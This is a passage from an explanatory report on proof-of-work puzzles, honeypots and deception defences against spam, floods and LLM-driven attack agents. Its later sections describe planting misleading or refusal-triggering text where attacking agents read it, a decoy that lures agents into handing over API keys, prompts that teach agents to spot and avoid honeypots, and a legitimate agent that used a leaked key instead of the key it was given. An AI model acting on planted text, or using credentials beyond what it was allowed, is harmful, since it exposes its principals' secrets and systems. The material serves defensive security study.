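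A limit of 250 emails a day is only about four times what the average honest computer sends. The limit of 2,000 is 33 times the average, but spammers would buy fast machines while everyone else used what they had. The fourfold difference in solving speed reduces the margin to about eight. Laurie and Clayton had hoped for a margin of many thousands.

They then examined the mail records of about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. Most customers sent fewer than 60 emails a day, but 1.56 per cent sent more than four times this average and 0.62 per cent more than eight times. The hourly figures were worse, because many people switched on their computers shortly before sending mail, whereas a spammer's machine could solve puzzles all night. On this basis, the two limits would have obstructed 5 and 13 per cent of legitimate users.

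The result depends on how much spam is acceptable. The best filters of the time already reduced spam to 6 per cent of legitimate email. If proof-of-work only had to match them, the puzzle would take 58 seconds, limiting each infected machine to 1,500 emails a day. This would give honest senders a 25-fold margin, but it would mean rebuilding the email system to do only as well as filters people could already buy.

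Back objected that the calculation ignored schemes that require proof-of-work only for introductions, so that people who already correspond do none. Laurie (2004), in *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, replied that the aim had been to test proof-of-work alone, and that such schemes brought many complications. He wrote that the figures supported the view that proof-of-work "cannot be a complete solution in itself".

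### Prices that depend on reputation

Liu and Camp (2006), in *Proof of Work can Work*, answered that the amount of work required could vary with the sender's record. They took their figures from the first version of Laurie and Clayton's paper, which gave 50 seconds as the work needed to make spam unprofitable and the same 346 seconds for infected machines.

In the simpler of Liu and Camp's two schemes, a computer at an unfamiliar internet address must do 350 seconds of computation for each of its first 14 emails and 10 seconds for each email after that. If a spam filter flags an email, the requirement goes back to 350 seconds for the next 14. Liu and Camp justified the high initial requirement with an estimate from the security company CipherTrust that more than 95 per cent of email from previously unseen addresses was spam or otherwise malicious.

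A simulation used a filter that caught 99 per cent of spam and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of legitimate email. The proof-of-work took spammers an average of 349 seconds per email and legitimate senders about 52. A rough calculation gives a similar figure for legitimate senders. Their proof-of-work takes 350 seconds if the filter has flagged any of their previous 14 emails, and 10 seconds otherwise. The probability of at least one flag is 1 − 0.99^14, or about 13 per cent, so the average is 0.869 × 10 + 0.131 × 350, or about 55 seconds.

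So most of an honest sender's computation time comes from the filter's mistakes, which add more than 40 seconds to the normal 10. This calculation leaves out the time new senders spend building a reputation. Their first 14 emails take 4,900 seconds of computation, or more than 80 minutes.

In their reply, Liu and Camp concede the main point, that requiring the same amount of work from everyone would stop legitimate users if it were enough to stop spammers. In a longer version, *When Proof of Work Works* (Liu and Camp, 2006), they tested other amounts and found that trusted senders could even do no work if the filter reliably identified spammers. The puzzle would then only impose work on the senders the filter selected.

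The original puzzle required no judgement about the sender, but the revised version uses a policy to decide whom it affects, so it needs a rule for recognising spam and a record of each address's behaviour. The record outlasts the exchange and can also increase the work required of other people who share the address.

The best reason to add the puzzle to a filter that already recognises 99 per cent of spam is that it makes the filter's mistakes less serious. If the filter simply deleted what it caught, some legitimate email would disappear. With the puzzle, the sender can still deliver that email by letting a computer work for about six minutes. In *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, Gardner-Stephen proposed a similar system that requires work only for email a filter already suspects. Laurie and Clayton had foreseen such combinations and expected them to be complex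 and fragile.

### Tor's adjustable puzzle

Reputation doesn't help a service that can't tell its visitors apart. Tor is a network that hides its users' internet addresses by passing their traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, called relays. An onion service is a website or other service that people can reach only through Tor, which also hides the service's location. Because Tor hides visitors' addresses, the operator can't block an abusive one or limit the number of requests from it.

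To connect to an onion service, a client chooses a relay as a meeting point and sends the service an introduction request through another relay. The service responds by building its own chain of relays to the meeting point. This takes much more work than sending the request, so attackers can overload a service by flooding it with requests.

The Tor Project, which develops the software, added a puzzle against these floods in August 2023 with version 0.4.8. The Tor Project's *Proof Of Work (PoW) for Onion Services FAQ* and Lee and colleagues describe how it works:

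1. The service publishes a random number, called the seed, and a suggested level of effort along with the other information that clients need to reach it. The suggested effort is normally zero, so nobody has to solve anything.
2. When the service becomes overloaded, it raises the suggested effort. Each client downloads the new value, solves a puzzle based on the seed and includes the solution in its introduction request.
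3. The service checks the solution and places the request in a queue, with the highest effort first. It builds connections for the requests at the front.
4. The service regularly adjusts the suggested effort to its load. A new seed makes old solutions worthless.

Clients may do more or less work than the service suggests. A request without a solution still enters the queue, but behind every request that has one. The Tor Project compares this to a sold-out concert at which people can bid for tickets. To keep everyone else out, an attacker has to do more work than they do for every place in the queue, while a visitor needs only one place.

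The puzzle delays visitors only slightly at first. *Introducing Proof-of-Work Defense for Onion Services* (pavel, 2023), the announcement on Tor's blog, gives initial solving times of 5 milliseconds on faster computers and 30 on slower ones, which can rise to about a minute during an attack. Its claim that solving the puzzle proves a visitor's humanity is wrong, since a program can solve it without any human present. The FAQ more accurately describes the puzzle as a way to verify effort but not users.

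The Tor Project's *Onion service proof-of-work*, part of its technical specification, explains that Tor's developers chose a puzzle called Equi-X partly to reduce the advantage graphics cards have over ordinary processors. The hash function inside Equi-X changes with every seed, so nobody can build a specialised chip for one fixed function. The difficulty also rises in small steps, whereas each additional zero bit in Hashcash doubles the work.

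Solving times still differ greatly between devices. On processors that are not 64-bit, the software usually runs the hash function by a slower method that takes 10 to 40 times as long. According to the FAQ, people with slow devices may be unable to connect during an attack because their requests time out before the device solves the puzzle.

Laurie and Clayton thought a virus could solve puzzles on infected computers at low priority without the owners noticing. The Tor Project replies that owners would notice a computer working at full power from its noisy fan, hot case or flat battery, and that criminals could earn money by using the same machines to mine cryptocurrency. Low priority would hide the slowdown but not the heat, so the Tor Project's view seems more realistic for phones and laptops. Neither side offers measurements, and the Tor Project says it isn't trying to stop arbitrarily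 large attackers.

Several important services have adopted the puzzle, including the CIA's onion site. SecureDrop, which lets sources send documents to journalists anonymously, has enabled it by default in new installations since version 2.9.0, according to its *Tor Proof-of-Work Defense on the Source Interface*. There is little evidence about how many attacks the puzzle has prevented. The Tor Project tested it only on a small scale, to avoid disrupting the network, and points out that attacks that never happen are hard to count. However, Lee and colleagues found that the puzzle was effective against floods and added little delay in experiments on the live network. Connecting to an onion service already takes about ten seconds, so its users are less likely to notice a few more seconds.

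They also found that an attacker with a few ordinary laptops could make a service raise its suggested effort for everybody, without sending enough traffic to congest it. Most legitimate clients then failed to connect even after 60 seconds. The attack cost a couple of dollars an hour, less than a hundredth of the cost of a traditional flood. The Tor Project acknowledged the problem and was working on a fix when the paper appeared.

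Lee and colleagues trace the weakness to a trade-off. Raising the effort quickly lets an attacker inflate it with few resources, while raising it slowly lets a sudden flood congest the service. They proposed a new rule for adjusting the effort, with one setting that lets operators balance the two risks. With suitable settings, an attacker would need more than 80 per cent of the resources of a traditional flood to inflate the effort.

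For an individual client, the puzzle meets the conditions for a confined countermeasure. The client has asked to connect, it uses only its own computing power, and it can stop at any time. The service gains nothing of value from the work, unlike the owner of a web page that makes visitors mine cryptocurrency. But the suggested effort applies to all clients, so an attacker's requests can raise it for people who have no part in the attack. A sudden crowd of genuine readers can have the same effect, for example when a news site publishes a popular story.

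Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services (Extended Version)* that publishing the effort level reveals changes in a service's load, which a network operator with traffic records could use to help find the service's location.

### Puzzles against AI crawlers

Anubis, released in 2025, brought proof-of-work to ordinary websites. To keep out AI crawlers, it makes a visitor's browser solve a hash puzzle before the site shows the page. Unlike a maze, it puts little load on the server, which only has to send the puzzle and check a hash.

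Crawlers sent Silvers's endless website a billion requests in five months. If each request had required a puzzle with *k* = 20, the crawlers would have had to compute about 10^15 hashes in total. One machine computing 100 million hashes a second could have done this in 121 days, less time than the crawling took. At an assumed rent of one dollar an hour, the machine would have cost about $2,900, or $3 for every million pages.

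This is a small cost for a company that trains language models, but human visitors would wait about a second for every page. A site can reduce the waiting by letting one solution cover many pages, but that also reduces a crawler's costs. If each solution opened 1,000 pages, crawling the billion pages would cost about $3. Raising the difficulty would lead to Laurie and Clayton's problem, because visitors with slow phones would give up long before the cost mattered to a large company.

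A puzzle is much more effective against a crawler that cannot run the code in a web page, because such a crawler cannot solve it. This protection lasts only until the crawler's developer adds a solver.

An LLM agent that uses an ordinary browser doesn't need a special solver, since the browser runs the puzzle like any other code on the page. Solving a separate puzzle at *k* = 20 for each of 10,000 requests would take about three hours of computation in the browser, or less than two minutes on the faster machine. A large-scale attack with ARTEX costs a few hundred dollars, and two minutes of rented computing time would add only a few cents.

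## How honeypots select whom they affect

A honeypot burdens only the clients that contact it, unlike a proof-of-work puzzle, which burdens every client that wants the service. The operator sets up a server, an account or a file that nobody in the organisation needs and records whoever uses it. According to Ghifiardi's *Optional Traps* (2026), the premise of the technique is that legitimate users never touch a fake asset, so any touch is strong evidence of an intruder.

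A honeypot's operator doesn't need to know what hostile behaviour looks like. A program that monitors a real mail server has to tell hostile logins from ordinary ones, so its designer must know or guess how they differ. The operator of a decoy mail server only has to know that nobody in the organisation has work to do there, so none of its logins are ordinary. A decoy can therefore expose new kinds of attack, as well as intruders who log in with a valid stolen password.

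### Decoy servers and decoy data

Honeypots differ in how much of a real system they offer. *OllamaDrama* (2026) distinguishes three levels: a low-interaction honeypot imitates only the outline of a service, a medium-interaction honeypot provides some of its functions, and a high-interaction honeypot exposes a complete system. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) explains that more realism brings more risk. A honeypot that answers commands using a few simple rules gives an intruder almost nothing to take over, but attackers easily recognise its replies as false. A honeypot that runs real software keeps attackers busy for longer, but they may take control of it, so the operator has to isolate it.

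In an LLM-driven honeypot, a language model writes the replies that a real system would give, but there is no real system behind it. *SoK* (Bridges and Mitchell, 2025) describes the hope that this would finally combine realism with low risk. Vero and colleagues tested the idea with honeypots that imitated 16 web applications. AI agents attacked them with goals such as deleting a database table. The LLM-driven honeypots received an average of 78.5 requests per attack, compared with 30.7 for honeypots that followed fixed rules. The agents could report a honeypot and leave, but in most configurations they identified it well below 40 per cent of the time.

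A honeypot's level of interaction has little effect on who connects to it, since an intruder has to connect before finding out how much of the system is real. The level mainly determines what the operator can learn after that.

A honeytoken is decoy data rather than a decoy machine. *Act as a Honeytoken Generator!* (2024) covers seven types, including configuration files, databases, invoices and honeywords, which are false passwords mixed in with real ones. A thief who cracks the password file can't tell which are genuine, and reveals the theft by trying a false one. Because the alert depends on use, a honeytoken can sit inside a working system. A nightly backup program may copy a file of fake passwords without raising an alarm, since it never tries to log in with them. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky designed honeytokens specifically to lure LLM agents.

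### Why most of a decoy's alerts are right

Attacks are rare compared with ordinary use, so most of an accurate detector's alarms can still be false. In an illustrative example, a network has 1,000,000 benign sessions and 100 hostile ones. A behavioural detector that recognises 90 per cent of the hostile sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the benign ones flags 90 hostile sessions and 1,000 benign ones. A decoy on the same network attracts 60 hostile sessions and 10 benign ones, in which somebody mistyped an address or opened the wrong folder.

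| | Benign sessions flagged | Hostile sessions flagged | Share of alerts that are right | Share of attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural detector | 1,000 | 90 | 90 / 1,090 = 8% | 90% |
| Decoy | 10 | 60 | 60 / 70 = 86% | 60% |

An analyst who checks every alert would investigate about twelve detector alerts for each real attack, but only seven decoy alerts for every six attacks. To match the decoy, the detector would have to cut its false alarms from 1,000 to at most 15 per million benign sessions.

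The decoy misses 40 of the 100 attacks, so it can't replace the detector. Its accuracy also depends on where the operator puts it. If a network inventory program contacted the decoy in 1,000 sessions, only about 6 per cent of its alerts would be correct, a lower share than the detector's. Cook's monitoring software caused the same problem for LaBrea. A decoy on the open internet also receives visits from companies such as Censys that scan every address they can reach, so a visit there is much weaker evidence of an attack than one to a decoy inside a private network.

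### Decoys against human attackers

*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues) describes an experiment in which researchers independently varied whether the network contained decoys and whether they told participants about deception. One of the four resulting groups was told about deception but had no decoys on its network. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues) reports that the experiment's 138 participants were all professional penetration testers who spent a full day attacking a test network.

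Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *Rouxii*, summarise results showing that participants who had only heard that deception might be present made less progress and put in more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. Combining decoys with such a warning also slowed attackers who never spotted the decoys.

In pilot studies before Tularosa, attackers often mistook real machines for decoys, according to an excerpt from the US National Security Agency's review *The Next Wave* on the website of Acalvio, a deception company. A warning that a network contains decoys can therefore protect its real machines too. The warning barely affects honest users, who keep using the servers their jobs require, but it hinders anyone who has to work out which servers are real. However, the Tularosa participants had been assigned one network to attack, whereas a criminal who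 grew suspicious could try another victim.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) studied decoys with 121 organisations and 14 commercial suppliers, including ten product trials in settings from cloud services to industrial equipment, according to Briefly's *The NCSC touts honeypots and 'cyber deception' tactics*. The centre found that decoys could reveal activity in many systems, including old and unusual ones. It warned that badly configured decoys may miss attacks, create a false sense of security or give attackers a way in, according to Briefly's *NCSC finds cyber deception tools work, if deployed right*.

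Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* lists the difficulty of measuring outcomes among the centre's five findings. The trials are therefore better evidence about the practical difficulties of using decoys than about how many attacks decoys catch. *Cyber Deception in Practice* (2025) notes that most organisations also wanted to keep their decoys secret, despite evidence that public awareness of them can disrupt attackers. If the Tularosa result holds outside the laboratory, these organisations are giving up part of the benefit.

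### AI agents and obvious bait

*Honeyquest* is a questionnaire that tests how tempting a decoy is without anyone having to build it. Participants see text from an imaginary system, such as a file listing or a web server's reply, and mark the lines they would attack and the lines they suspect are traps. The original experiment tested 25 deception techniques and 19 real security weaknesses on 47 people.

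Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai gave the questionnaire to 21 language models from ten providers in their 2026 paper "Honeyquest for LLMs". The models made 10,962 decisions about 174 pieces of text, which works out at exactly three answers from each model to each text. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), the company's white paper on the study, gives the share of traps that each group marked for attack:

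| Where the trap was | 21 models | 47 people |
|---|---|---|
| File systems | 82% | 42% |
| Web server settings (.htaccess files) | 87% | 54% |
| Web server replies | 84% | 36% |
| Web requests | 70% | 30% |
| Overall | 78.5% | 37% |

The models often attacked traps that they had already identified. When a model wrote in its reasoning that it suspected a trap, it marked the trap for attack 73 per cent of the time and avoided it only 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised a trap in 98 per cent of its reasoning and took 73 per cent of the bait. Llama 4 Maverick recognised traps only 10 per cent of the time but took almost as much bait, 68 per cent. Across all 21 models, recognising traps was almost uncorrelated with attacking them (0.08).

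The white paper concludes that a capable attacker's awareness and behaviour are "decoupled". A simpler explanation is that marking a line on a questionnaire has no consequences. Claude Opus 4.7 described a web server's absurdly old version number as "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing", which is a sensible answer when probing can't set off an alarm or get anyone disconnected.

The models also marked real vulnerabilities at almost the same rate as traps, 77.6 per cent compared with 78.5. People marked vulnerabilities 44 per cent of the time and traps 37 per cent. The models may have marked most things that looked interesting, while people were more selective and slightly better at telling the two apart. The comparison is rough because the traps and the vulnerabilities were different items.

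The experiment was also far from a real attack. hrbrmstr (2026) points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* that each model answered a fixed prompt in a single turn, without tools or memory, and judged only the kind of information an attacker collects at the start. Horizon3.ai also has a commercial interest in the subject. In *Beyond the Perimeter*, it describes itself as a partner in the NCSC's programme and promises to use the lessons to improve its products.

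When a decoy appeared near a real weakness, people were 22 per cent less likely to target the weakness. The models showed no significant change, because they could mark both. If agents behave this way in real attacks, a decoy will still reveal them but won't draw them away from anything valuable.

Tracebit, a company that sells canaries (its name for decoys that raise an alert), set ten leading models to attack a real cloud environment and told some of the agents that deception might be present. According to hrbrmstr, this warning sharply reduced the agents' success, including that of Claude Opus 4.7. Prinos and colleagues say that the conflict with their own results needs further work. The results may differ because an agent that suspects a trap in a live attack can change its route or give up, which a model filling in a questionnaire cannot do.

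Tracebit reports that no agent in a later experiment completed an attack without triggering at least one canary. This is a vendor's test of its own product, but it suggests that agents touch decoys in practice.

### Decoys that an attacker can ignore

Ghifiardi found that the position of a decoy can matter more than how tempting it is. The experiments used a mock web service that let clients with a secret key export its records. A debugging page leaked the real key, and Ghifiardi placed several decoys around it, including a backup file that contained a fake key. An agent running a small language model (9.7 billion parameters) read the real key, exported the records in six requests and never looked at a decoy. It did the same in a second session with more elaborate decoys. Two sessions are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that an attacker with a working route doesn't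 need to explore.

In the next experiment, Ghifiardi put the bait where the leak had been. An even smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, attacked three versions of the service 20 times each:

- When the page leaked the real key, the agent exported the records in all 20 sessions.
- When Ghifiardi removed the page, it never succeeded.
- When the page supplied a fake key instead, it also never succeeded. In 19 of the 20 sessions it tried the fake key, and the service then blocked it for 15 minutes.

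Fixing the leak therefore accounted for all the prevention that Ghifiardi could measure. The fake key revealed that an attack had taken place and which client was responsible. With only 20 sessions in each group, the agent's true success rate against either defence could still be as high as 16 per cent. The instructions told the agent where to look, so the 19 sessions show that it would use a key it found, but not that it would find one unaided.

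Ghifiardi's fake key is a confined countermeasure, but the 15-minute block, like any block that outlasts the exchange, is not.

The alert can trigger a block quickly enough to interrupt an automated attack. In a test on Google's cloud, an attacking client that held a valid key logged in to a decoy and then tried to export the records. The service refused the export within 303 milliseconds of when the login began. Another client made 100 requests after the block, and all succeeded.

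### Agents that know what to look for

The agents in most of these experiments had no special knowledge of honeypots. Cordeiro and colleagues tested the effect of giving agents that knowledge. Their attack program, Rouxii, used three reasoning models against eleven network setups and produced 1,544 reports. It ran in two versions that differed only in their prompts, and one prompt explained the known signs of a honeypot.

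The agents correctly identified 19 per cent of the honeypots without the explanation and 97 per cent with it. The gap was widest for imitations of industrial equipment, where the rate rose from 11 to 97 per cent. The agents mistook a real service for a honeypot only 0.7 per cent of the time. The signs appeared in the data at nearly the same rate in both versions, so the uninformed agents had the evidence but failed to interpret it.

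This may also explain why a vague warning about decoys can slow an attacker down. Participants in the Tularosa study knew that decoys might exist but couldn't reliably pick them out, so they had reason to distrust real machines as well. An agent that recognises nearly all the decoys and almost never mistakes a real service for one has little reason to hesitate.

False alarms are also a much smaller problem for an attacker than for a defender. An agent that wrongly avoids 0.7 per cent of real machines loses seven targets in every thousand and can attack the rest. A defender whose detector had the same false-alarm rate would have to deal with 7,000 false alarms in every million benign sessions.

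Recognising a honeypot only helps an attacker who then leaves it alone, which the models in the Honeyquest experiment often failed to do. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a procedure for acting on its suspicions. The agent had a limited budget for attacking 20 machines, eight of which were honeypots. An initial check rejected four of the honeypots and none of the 12 genuine machines. A second check, made after the agent had broken into a machine, correctly classified all 16 machines it was tested on.

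The second check reduced the average amount the agent wasted on each honeypot it entered from 50 cents to about 4 cents. With a budget of five dollars, the agent broke into an average of 3.66 genuine machines, compared with 3.00 when it divided the money equally and 2.33 when it chose targets at random. Each of these averages comes from only three runs. The perfect score on the second check is also due in large part to the testbed, because Xie and colleagues had configured the honeypots and the genuine machines to differ in the property that the check measured.

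The 97 per cent figure in the Rouxii experiment is similarly limited to widely available honeypots whose weaknesses other researchers had already described. A decoy built for one organisation might be harder to spot, but many operators don't make that effort. Cordeiro and colleagues cite an internet-wide survey that found 7,605 honeypots, 27 per cent of which had not been updated for 31 months.

A honeypot can become a liability once an attacker recognises it. Cordeiro and colleagues disabled one honeypot without alerting its monitoring and changed the data that another gave to later visitors. They then reported the flaws to the maintainers.

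### Catching the unwary

A decoy affects only clients that touch something they don't need. Many hostile clients do this, but careful attackers avoid it, and so do those who already have a working route to the target. A few paragraphs in its prompt can make an AI agent this careful. Anyone who added such a prompt to a widely copied tool like ARTEX could spread the same caution to every later user with no extra effort.

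Clients with no hostile purpose can also take the bait. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate agent worked alongside several attacking ones. It had the correct key in its instructions, but it fetched the debugging page, used the key it found there instead, and was blocked. In another test with a different model, the legitimate agent saw the bait and left it alone. These are single cases with small models, so they don't show how often this happens, but they undermine the premise that only an intruder would touch a decoy. Unlike an employee with a working password, who has no reason to try another, an agent may try whatever looks useful for its task, even though its principal never intended an attack.

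Both changes would weaken the decoy in the illustrative network, where 10 benign and 60 hostile sessions touched it:

| Change | Benign sessions | Hostile sessions | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 60 | 86% |
| Legitimate agents also take the bait | 100 | 60 | 38% |
| Nine in ten of the hostile sessions now avoid it | 10 | 6 | 38% |
| Both | 100 | 6 | 6% |

With both changes, the decoy would find only 6 of the 100 attacks, and its alerts would be less reliable than the behavioural detector's. An operator can limit false alerts by keeping legitimate agents away from the decoys. Missed attacks are harder to prevent, because the attacker decides how careful to be.

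A decoy can also reveal which language model is driving a visiting agent. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, built decoy services that require an agent to write some text before it receives the credentials it wants. From that text, they identified which of 15 models the agent was using, with about 90 per cent accuracy. But attackers and honest users can run the same model, so identifying it doesn't establish who sent the agent or why.

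The response to an alert therefore has to be tolerable for an innocent visitor. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and choosing narrow, reversible measures. The block would have delayed the mistaken agent's owner by 15 minutes.

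## How deceptive responses mislead an attacker

A decoy alerts the defender to a break-in, and its replies can also change what the intruder does next. An outside attacker can't look inside the target, so they have to infer its software and weaknesses from its replies. If a server falsely reports that it runs an old version of a program, an attacker who believes this will try exploits for that version, and they will all fail.

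LLM agents are especially vulnerable to false replies because each reply stays in the agent's context and can influence every later choice.

Deception can defeat an attack by using up the time or money the attacker has set aside for it. It can also lead the attacker to stop early, believing that the attack has succeeded or that the target isn't worth attacking. An attacker can overcome a delay by spending more time or money, but has no reason to do so if the attack seems finished.

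### How AgentSnare builds a false machine

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSnare*, describe a system that invents a computer while an agent explores it. The main difficulty is consistency. An agent that finds a password in one file will soon try it somewhere else, and a language model that makes up each reply separately may contradict what it wrote earlier. AgentSnare therefore uses a language model to invent things and ordinary program code to remember them:

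1. A program in front of the real web application adds hints about a maintenance login to places that attackers usually inspect, such as robots.txt and the comments in a page's source code. It does not change how the application handles requests, so any real weakness stays open.
2. An agent that follows a hint logs in to what looks like an ordinary server and types a command, for example to read a settings file.
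3. AgentSnare looks for the file in its ledger, a record of everything it has invented so far. If the file is there, program code produces the reply without the language model.
4. If the file is new, a small language model proposes a reply and lists the facts that the reply depends on. A settings file that mentions a database account, for instance, requires a database server and an account. A map of connected leads limits what the model may add, so the settings file can reveal a password but not an unrelated way to become administrator.
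5. Program code checks that the proposal fits the command, agrees with the ledger and reveals no real secrets. If the proposal fails, the agent receives an error message that adds no new facts.
6. If the proposal passes, AgentSnare adds the facts to the ledger and sends the reply. When the agent changes or deletes something, the ledger records that too.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues trained the small model on simulated attacks, in which a larger model played the attacker and also invented the decoys. For each command, the larger model wrote several possible replies and simulated the attacker's next moves after each. They kept the reply that most often led the attacker to keep exploring the decoy. The small model learned from almost 25,000 of these choices, so it was trained to hold the attacker's interest as well as to be believable.

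### What AgentSnare prevented

The main test used 15 web applications from CVE-Bench, a collection of applications with real, publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. Four language models attacked each application, which gave 60 pairs of attacker and vulnerability. Each model had three attempts at each application, with up to 200 tool calls, such as commands and web requests, per attempt. A pair counted as exploited if CVE-Bench's checker confirmed at least one success against the real application.

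The test compared AgentSnare with two other decoy servers, Cowrie and HoneyLLMd, using the same hints for all three. Cowrie is a widely used honeypot with a fixed set of files and scripted replies, and HoneyLLMd uses a language model to adapt its replies to the attack. Another comparison used 13 fixed traps, such as misleading files, without a decoy server.

| Defence | Tool calls that went to the decoy | Calls that stayed in the decoy after first entry | Claims of success that rested on decoy evidence | Pairs exploited |
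|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| 13 fixed traps | – | – | – | 29 of 60 |
| Cowrie | 15.6% | 19.9% | 28.9% | 19 of 60 |
| HoneyLLMd | 28.4% | 34.3% | 71.4% | 13 of 60 |
| AgentSnare | 49.9% | 57.2% | 89.5% | 0 of 60 |

With AgentSnare in place, attackers achieved no verified exploits in 60 pairs, but they failed on 31 of those pairs even without a defence. AgentSnare therefore protected only 29 pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.3 accounted for 24 of them.

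Half of the agents' calls still went to the real application or to work on their own machines, yet surprisingly none of these led to an exploit. The agents apparently mistook the decoy for the real target, which may explain this. They claimed success an average of four times per attempt, and nine in ten of these claims offered something from the decoy as proof. A criminal has no official checker to reject such a claim, so an agent outside the laboratory might stop at the first one.

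The decoy also worked against Rouxii, the attack program that Cordeiro and colleagues built to recognise honeypots. With GPT-5.4 as its model, Rouxii sent 40 per cent of its calls to the decoy and exploited nothing. It was fooled less often about its own success, with 78 per cent of its claims resting on decoy evidence, compared with 97 per cent for the ordinary agent using the same model. However, Rouxii exploited only three of the 15 applications without a defence, so AgentSnare had few attacks to prevent in this test.

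Another experiment tested the ledger's effect separately from that of the language model writing the replies. The attacker, MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, exploited six of the 15 applications when they had no defence. It exploited four when a larger commercial model wrote the replies without a ledger, and one when the same model used the ledger. When AgentSnare's small trained model used the ledger, the attacker exploited none. With only 15 applications, the difference between one and none could be due to chance.

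The small model also makes the defence affordable. It runs on a single graphics card and answers a typical command in about 160 milliseconds, even with 32 attackers connected at once. The commercial models that Wang, Zhao and colleagues priced would cost about $0.30 to $3.61 for each agent trapped, so attackers could raise the defender's costs by sending more agents.

### Fixed traps and newer agents

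The 13 fixed traps made no difference in this test. A year earlier, in 2025, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had reported that similar traps protected 11 practice machines from LLM agents with a 100 per cent success rate.

The open-source tool CHeaT plants text in data that an attacking AI agent is likely to read on the protected machine, such as logs, configuration files and the messages that services send when someone connects. Some of the text makes valuable files look unimportant, and some traps the agent in an endless loop or gives it too many leads to follow. A false notice can also persuade it to give up. To avoid confusing legitimate users, the defender puts the text in places they rarely read, such as comments in a web page's source code.

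Ayzenshteyn and colleagues based these traps on weaknesses they had seen in agents. The agents treated everything they read as reliable and tended to exhaust one lead before trying another. They also had short memories. The attack program PentestGPT, for example, kept only its last five commands in its conversation history. A few of the traps also make the agent run code on the attacker's own machine, as the defence system Mantis does.

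Agents in the AgentSnare test dealt with the fixed traps easily. They ignored six of the 13 because the bait was unrelated to what they were trying at the time, and dropped another five after one or two checks. In the last two cases, they had already found a working route into the real application and kept to it.

Newer models probably explain part of the difference. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues observed the habit of exhausting one lead at a time in GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, which are much older than the models that attacked AgentSnare. But the two tests also used different targets, and the researchers who reported that fixed traps failed were presenting a replacement for them.

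The 2025 result also depends on no person stepping in when the agent gets stuck. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues argue that human help would cancel the advantage of using a fast, automated attacker. This argument is less convincing for a group like the one CrowdStrike observed using ARTEX, in which a human guided the key decisions and could have told a stuck agent to move on.

### When the real weakness is easy to find

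AgentSnare left the real weakness open and still prevented every verified exploit. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) had much less success with a similar arrangement. It used a web application with a real SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query, and put a decoy address next to it. Eight attack programs each made three attempts with each of two language models, for a total of 48 attempts.

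Without a defence, 46 of the 48 attempts succeeded (95.8 per cent). A fixed false reply reduced this to 44. AgentTrap, which adapts its replies to the agent's actions and the state of the real application, reduced it to 38 (79.2 per cent).

The results differ partly because the flaw in the AgentTrap test was so easy to exploit. Suppose an agent has a budget of *B* tool calls, a decoy absorbs a fraction *d* of them, and the real exploit takes *n* calls. If the decoy does nothing except absorb calls, the agent succeeds when

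(1 − *d*)*B* ≥ *n*.

An agent limited to 200 calls has 100 left for the real target if a decoy absorbs half. The agent in Ghifiardi's first experiment needed only six requests to steal the records, so a decoy would have had to absorb more than 97 per cent of a 200-call budget to stop it. Doubling the budget to 400 calls would also offset a decoy that absorbs half.

The formula doesn't account for false beliefs, which seem to explain most of AgentTrap's limited success. Five of the eight exploits it prevented involved one language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in two attack programs, CAI and PentestAgent. The decoy told these agents that privileged access required an API key, a secret code that identifies a program to an online service. In all six attempts with this model, the agents found a key on their own machine, sent it to the decoy and never exploited the real flaw. In the other 42 attempts,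 successful attacks fell only from 41 to 38.

The false reply affects only the attacker's interaction with the decoy, but using it to obtain the key goes further, because the key was on the attacker's machine and wasn't part of the exchange until the decoy requested it. AgentTrap captured keys in nine of the 48 attempts. In three of the attack programs, Claude models identified the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. The program Strix was safe because it ran its attack tools in a sandbox that couldn't reach the key.

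A defender who knows about an easily exploited weakness should fix it. In Ghifiardi's later experiment, doing so stopped every theft without any deception. False replies are more useful for protecting weaknesses that the defender hasn't found yet, and they work better when those weaknesses take an attacker many steps to exploit.

### Text that makes the attacker's model refuse

A reply can also stop an agent without containing anything false. Companies that provide language models train them to refuse certain subjects, and some also filter inputs and outputs. If a defender plants text about one of those subjects where an attacking agent will read it, the model or its provider may end the attack.

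The canary company Tracebit calls such a text a context bomb. Its study *Context Bombs* (July 2026) tests the technique, which the company now sells as an option in its product. The researchers built an Amazon cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack paths. They gave agents a low-level login and told them to do as much as they could without destroying anything. In the defended version of the account, one decoy secret contained a context bomb.

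The study covers 152 runs by five models. The share of runs that completed at least one attack path fell from 91 per cent in the clean account to 15 per cent in the defended one. The share that gained full administrator access fell from 57 to 5 per cent, and for Claude Opus 4.8 it fell from 93 per cent to zero.

Different texts made different models refuse. References to dangerous biological topics stopped Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while references in Chinese to politically sensitive topics usually stopped the three Chinese models. The researchers mostly avoided text about hacking, because an agent that had reached the decoy was clearly willing to hack. Many texts that caused a refusal on their own failed to do so during an attack, when the agent had already read tens of thousands of tokens.

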